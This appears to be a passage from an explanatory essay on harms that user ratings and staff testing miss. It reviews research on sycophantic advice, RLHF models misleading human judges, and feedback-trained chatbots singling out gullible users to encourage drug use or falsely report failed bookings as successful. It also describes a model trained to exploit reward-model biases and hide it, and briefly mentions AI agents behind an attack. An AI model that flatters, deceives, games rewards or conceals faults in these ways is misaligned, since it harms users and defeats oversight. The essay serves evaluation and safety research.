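Keeping a test private makes it harder for models to train on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. They can't check whether CursorBench's graders reject good solutions, or whether its tasks favour one company's models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors (2025)*, a paper on private evaluation, also classes Arena as private because Arena hides part of its process, even though the public supplies the votes. Epoch AI publishes CursorBench scores but copies them from Cursor's own table, so its listing isn't independent confirmation.

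Cursor has more reason than most to favour certain models, because its owner makes Grok, but there is no obvious sign that it does. On CursorBench 4.1, Grok 4.7's best score was 48.6%, well behind the leading model's 65.4%. Cursor also left Grok 4.5's CursorBench score out of that model's announcement because its code had leaked into the training data. But outsiders knew about the leak only because Cursor disclosed it.

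OpenAI's replayed conversations are even harder to share because they contain users' private messages. An outside evaluator could run such a test under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results with a description of the faults it found. When Cursor retires a version, it could also publish some tasks that contain no private code, whether its own or its customers'. Researchers could then check the old grading, and it would matter less by then if models learned the answers.

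## Harms that staff and users do not report

A test built from real use can cover a fault only after somebody has noticed it, and developers rely heavily on staff and users to notice faults. Their reports are biased because few people give feedback and employees' work differs from customers'. Even without these biases, if every user gave an honest opinion of every answer, developers would still miss several kinds of harm.

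| Harm | The user's honest opinion | What the user doesn't know or mention |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering advice | "Helpful and fair" | It made them less willing to apologise |
| A hidden error | "Correct" | The program fails on inputs they never tried |
| A delayed effect | "Good recommendation" | The television they bought lacks a feature they need |
| Harm to someone else | "It understood me" | The model judged their partner after hearing one side |
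| A rare failure | "No problems" | It happens in one conversation in 50,000, and not yet in theirs |

### Advice that people like

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model takes the user's side in a personal conflict. *Science* published it in March 2026, five months after a preprint with the same title.

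Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approve of what users have done or plan to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time. The models' average is reported as "48% higher", which probably means 48 percentage points, since the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would be 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

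When the models clearly approved or disapproved of a harmful act, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work, they also approved 47% of the time. The typical model gave a clear response to only 1,432 of the 6,560 descriptions, so it approved of roughly one in ten of them overall.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical model, over eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got support and people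 who got criticism.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

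People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the supportive model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits would therefore all favour the model that made people less willing to apologise. Making the tone friendlier or more machine-like didn't significantly change how people judged the dispute, so letting users choose a personality wouldn't solve the problem. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

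The experiments compare support with criticism, so they don't separate how much support raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not what people later did about their conflicts. The three experiments agree, which is encouraging, but the same team ran them all.

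In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Clio system to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

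People who give ratings aren't typical users, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what people did afterwards. But their result is what we would expect from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the riskier response, so replacing users' ratings with such a model's wouldn't fully solve the problem.

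Targeted tests suit this problem well because they don't depend on anyone disliking the answer. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require such tests before a model is released. A developer could present a model with disputes in which independent judges agree that the user was wrong, and count how often its answers contradict that judgment. The test would also need disputes in which the user was right, because otherwise a model that criticised everyone could pass. The results would also depend on who the judges are, since the members of one Reddit forum don't represent everybody's idea of good behaviour.

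Another approach is to warn users while they are being influenced. In an experiment for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a chatbot meant to shift their beliefs in a negative direction. Their beliefs moved by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat. Users who can see a tactic can also report it. However, the chatbot in the experiment was pursuing a goal, and warnings may work less well on simple agreement, which people tend to welcome.

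### Errors that people can't see

An honest user will approve a wrong answer that looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong answers more convincing. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT.

The researchers trained small models, with 7 billion weights, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came from either a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the reward depended only on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who check programs also tend to write a few simple tests.

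Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. Each had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. After the models were trained, these judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, although it was hardly more correct. They also approved a much larger share of the wrong work.

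| Task and reward | Wrong work approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless.

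If 30 of every 100 programs were wrong both before and after training, the students would have caught about 21 of them before and 16 after. A developer that counted complaints would see them fall by about a quarter and could mistake this for progress, even though the programs were no better.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short. In 86% to 88% of examples, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model got none of the story. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to give correct answers, and the reward model couldn't penalise wrong ones, so making arguments sound better was almost the only way to earn more reward.

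GPT-4o made the judgements about missing information. According to *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a copy of the critique on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the whole story. Its judgements are therefore probably good enough for a rough estimate.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they went back to shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or another of their changes must explain part of the original result. They retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. The original paper's first author told them that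 the missing information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had the whole story either. The original paper doesn't mention this, and those judges had other help.

The critique leaves largely intact the finding that people approved more of the trained models' mistakes, but it undermines the claim that standard training causes this. When a model can find the right answer, giving that answer may be the easiest way to convince people. The risk is probably greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model to do and for its users to check.

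Users could also learn of an error if the model admitted it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes these admissions unstable. The study tested models under controlled conditions, without human participants, and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in deployment.

Expert review is a better remedy here than more user feedback, provided the experts have more time and better tools than users do. Wen and colleagues knew which answers about the stories were correct because groups of three to five people had worked on each question without a time limit, and they checked the programs with an average of 34 tests each. A developer could have experts check a random 500 answers this thoroughly. If 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. Comparing the experts' verdicts with a survey of the same users would also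 show how often users approve a wrong answer. A quick review by staff wouldn't be enough, because staff can be misled in the same way as users.

### A model that treats susceptible users differently

Averages can also hide harm if a model behaves badly with only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated a developer that repeatedly trains its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights that Meta had trained to be safe, and trained it with KTO, which needs only single responses labelled good or bad.

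In one setting, the user asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. The other two settings involved advice on risky choices and political questions. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, for example by giving a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted a booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

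Real users wouldn't all reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging addiction, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users "gameable". These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. According to the paper, this also happened when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible.

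To see why training can produce this, suppose ordinary users score good advice 1 and harmful advice −1, and the 2% who are gameable give the opposite scores.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | −0.96 |
| Harmful advice only for gameable users | 1.00 |

The third policy scores highest, so training favours it if the model can distinguish the groups. But it raises the average by only 0.04, and most people in an A/B test would notice no change. If 50 testers were drawn at random from these users, there would be a 36% chance that none was gameable. Employees hired for their judgement might be even less likely to trigger the behaviour.

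Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the behaviour didn't fall by much. But the model scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given a developer false confidence. Without the safety examples, and with 2% of users gameable, the model scored the same on those tests as it had before learning the harmful behaviour.

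The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, trying a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is harder for a filter to recognise as harmful and for a user to complain about.

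The simulation differs from real deployment. Its conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the model learned only from ratings and the added safety examples. Companies combine ratings with other rewards, test the result and can withdraw it. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may know much more about each user than these models did. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent typical users, but argue that this matters little if a small minority of users is enough to teach a model harmful behavior. They didn't use real people because of cost and ethical problems, and cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support. Carroll, one of the simulation's two lead researchers, later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' study.

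Newer evidence suggests that simulated users can make a model look more manipulative than it would be with real ones. In the public policy experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which used real participants, an automatic judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses when researchers explicitly steered the model towards them and 8.8% when they didn't. Simulated conversations contained more of these cues in both conditions, probably because simulated participants behave differently. The flattering GPT-4o update showed that a similar process can affect a commercial product, but it flattered users in general. None of these works shows a commercial model learning to single out susceptible people.

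A developer can test whether a model treats users differently by sending it the same request with different descriptions of the user and comparing the answers. The descriptions should resemble the information the product would have, such as notes saved from earlier chats. Williams and colleagues point out that general tests may miss behaviour that appears only with certain cues from the training data. An outside auditor would therefore need access to that data, or at least to similar conversations, as well as the finished model.

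Auditors also need to show that they can find hidden faults. Anthropic tested this in early 2025 by training a model to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, then asking four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy for others to practise on in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Because the fault is known in advance, a developer could check which auditing methods detect it before relying on them. However, a method that finds a planted fault may miss one that arose by accident. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that was nearly perfect on a deliberately corrupted model did little better than chance on their model, whose fault was unintended.

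### Consequences that come later

Some advice seems good until the user acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, a user needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but has to ask the chatbot which models have it. Buying nothing scores 0, buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying one with it scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option.

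An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. If b is the user's estimate of the chance that the cheapest television has the feature, the expected value of buying it is

b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1

If the chatbot makes a false claim that raises b, the user's probability that the television has the feature, from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected value of buying it rises from −0.4 to 0.8, and the user leaves happier. But if the television lacks the feature, the purchase's real value is −1, and a rating given after the user finds this out no longer rewards the lie. An honest answer, after which the user buys nothing, has a higher value, 0.

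Waiting for people to experience real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, one language model plays a user who makes a decision. The model then receives a simulated outcome and compares the two services it was given. They trained some chatbots on judgements made after the simulated outcome and others on immediate judgements, then tested two of the chatbots with 200 people, 100 for each.

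| Result with real people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

On the first measure, the chatbots were practically tied. A larger test of immediate ratings might have found a reliable difference, but a difference in the same direction would have favoured the worse chatbot. The gap after people learned the outcome is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

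Shopping suits the method unusually well because the outcome is a simple fact about a product. Participants who didn't buy anything got no further information, so even hindsight wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had wrongly put someone off a good purchase. The paper acknowledges that simple simulations may not capture longer chains of cause and effect. If a chatbot gave advice on a quarrel, for example, the simulator would have to guess how a real friend would react to not getting an apology.

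Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to deceive the user, because what the chatbot says doesn't change the simulated facts. Removing that incentive is important, but a simulator that wrongly predicted that friends would forgive the user without an apology would still reward advice not to apologise.

A developer could instead measure real outcomes over several weeks by assigning users to two versions at random and later asking a sample of each group what they did and how it turned out. This would be better than measuring return visits, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. To detect a drop from 50% to 48% in the share who made up after a quarrel, the developer would need answers from about 9,800 people per version, which is feasible for a large company, though many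 people won't reply.

The questions should cover events as well as satisfaction, because people don't always regret bad advice. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had apparently come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as conspiracies against them, and often acted on those beliefs. Some ended relationships or lost money. Most still believed the story and expressed no regret. In about 50 other cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it at once, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

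### People outside the conversation

Users' partners and relatives can't rate what a model says about them. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting users' moral judgements, it most often did so by judging other people in their lives. After hearing only one side, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave them. Some of these partners may have been abusive, and the user may have needed to hear it, but the user's rating can't show whether the description was fair.

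Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may explain why people became less willing to apologise, although the researchers treat the finding as exploratory. Expert reviewers reading a sample of conversations could therefore check whether the model asked what the other person would say and whether it claimed to know their motives.

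A developer could test for this more directly by describing the same dispute to the model twice, once from each side. If the model told each person that they were right and the other was wrong, at least one answer would be mistaken, and the developer could tell without knowing who was at fault. Both accounts would have to contain the same facts, since the model could reasonably reach different conclusions if one person left something out. The test measures consistency, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about both people.

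People outside the conversation can sometimes complain publicly. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. But a person who never gets an apology is unlikely to know that a chatbot advised the other person not to give one.

### How many failures a clean record allows

Suppose a developer's staff use a new model in 100,000 sessions and see no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this happening is

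(1 − p)^100,000

If staff see no failures in 100,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. At any higher rate, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one failure. The general shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of sessions. A service with 100 million conversations a day could therefore have 3,000 failures daily without contradicting the staff's clean record, though the true number could also be zero.

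This calculation assumes that staff sessions resemble customers' sessions, that each session is independent, and that staff notice every failure. If staff miss some failures, the bound is higher.

| Assumption | Highest rate consistent with no reports | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and customers use the model alike, and staff notice every failure | 3 in 100,000 sessions | 3,000 |
| The same, but staff notice only half the failures | 6 in 100,000 sessions | 6,000 |
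| The failure occurs only in one kind of session, which makes up 0.1% of staff use and 1% of customer use | 3% of those sessions | 30,000 |

In the last row, staff have tried only 100 relevant sessions, so the other 99,900 provide no evidence about this failure. Relying on a small number of employees causes a similar problem. If 500 people produced all 100,000 sessions, and the failure affects only people with a particular vulnerability, the effective sample is 500. Even if staff were as likely as customers to have the vulnerability, having no affected employees would be consistent with up to 0.6% of people being affected.

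Ruling out rare failures through ordinary use takes many sessions. To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million sessions without a failure, equal to three days of the whole service's traffic. A staged release accumulates sessions faster than staff testing, but exposes customers to any failures. At a true rate of 3 in 100,000, releasing the model to 1% of traffic for a day would cause about 30 failures, and the developer might learn of them only if someone recognised them.

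Targeted tests need far fewer conversations than ordinary use to show that a model rarely fails in a known dangerous situation. If the situation arises in one conversation in 100,000, a model that has 100 million conversations a day will face it 1,000 times a day. Passing 3,000 realistic tests of the situation would show with 95% confidence that the model fails in it less than once a day. Ordinary use would take 300 million conversations to provide the same assurance.

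### What only real use reveals

Defenders of learning from deployment can reply that real use reveals problems nobody thought to test for. Sharma and colleagues' results support this. Some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and described themselves as its servants. A few of their conversations included code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Other users had Claude write romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including when to send them and which emoji to use. A team writing tests probably would not have invented either case in such detail.

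But these users mostly weren't complaining. Sharma and colleagues found the patterns because they examined conversations for specific risks, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. This is a good reason to study real use, but it gives much less support to the assumption that users' ratings will expose what matters. In the conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the people giving feedback or users' trust in AI.

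Even careful analysis of conversations will miss harm that users never mention. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases in which Claude had replaced a user's moral judgement with its own. They caution that this isn't evidence that it never happened, because their method detects a case only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation.
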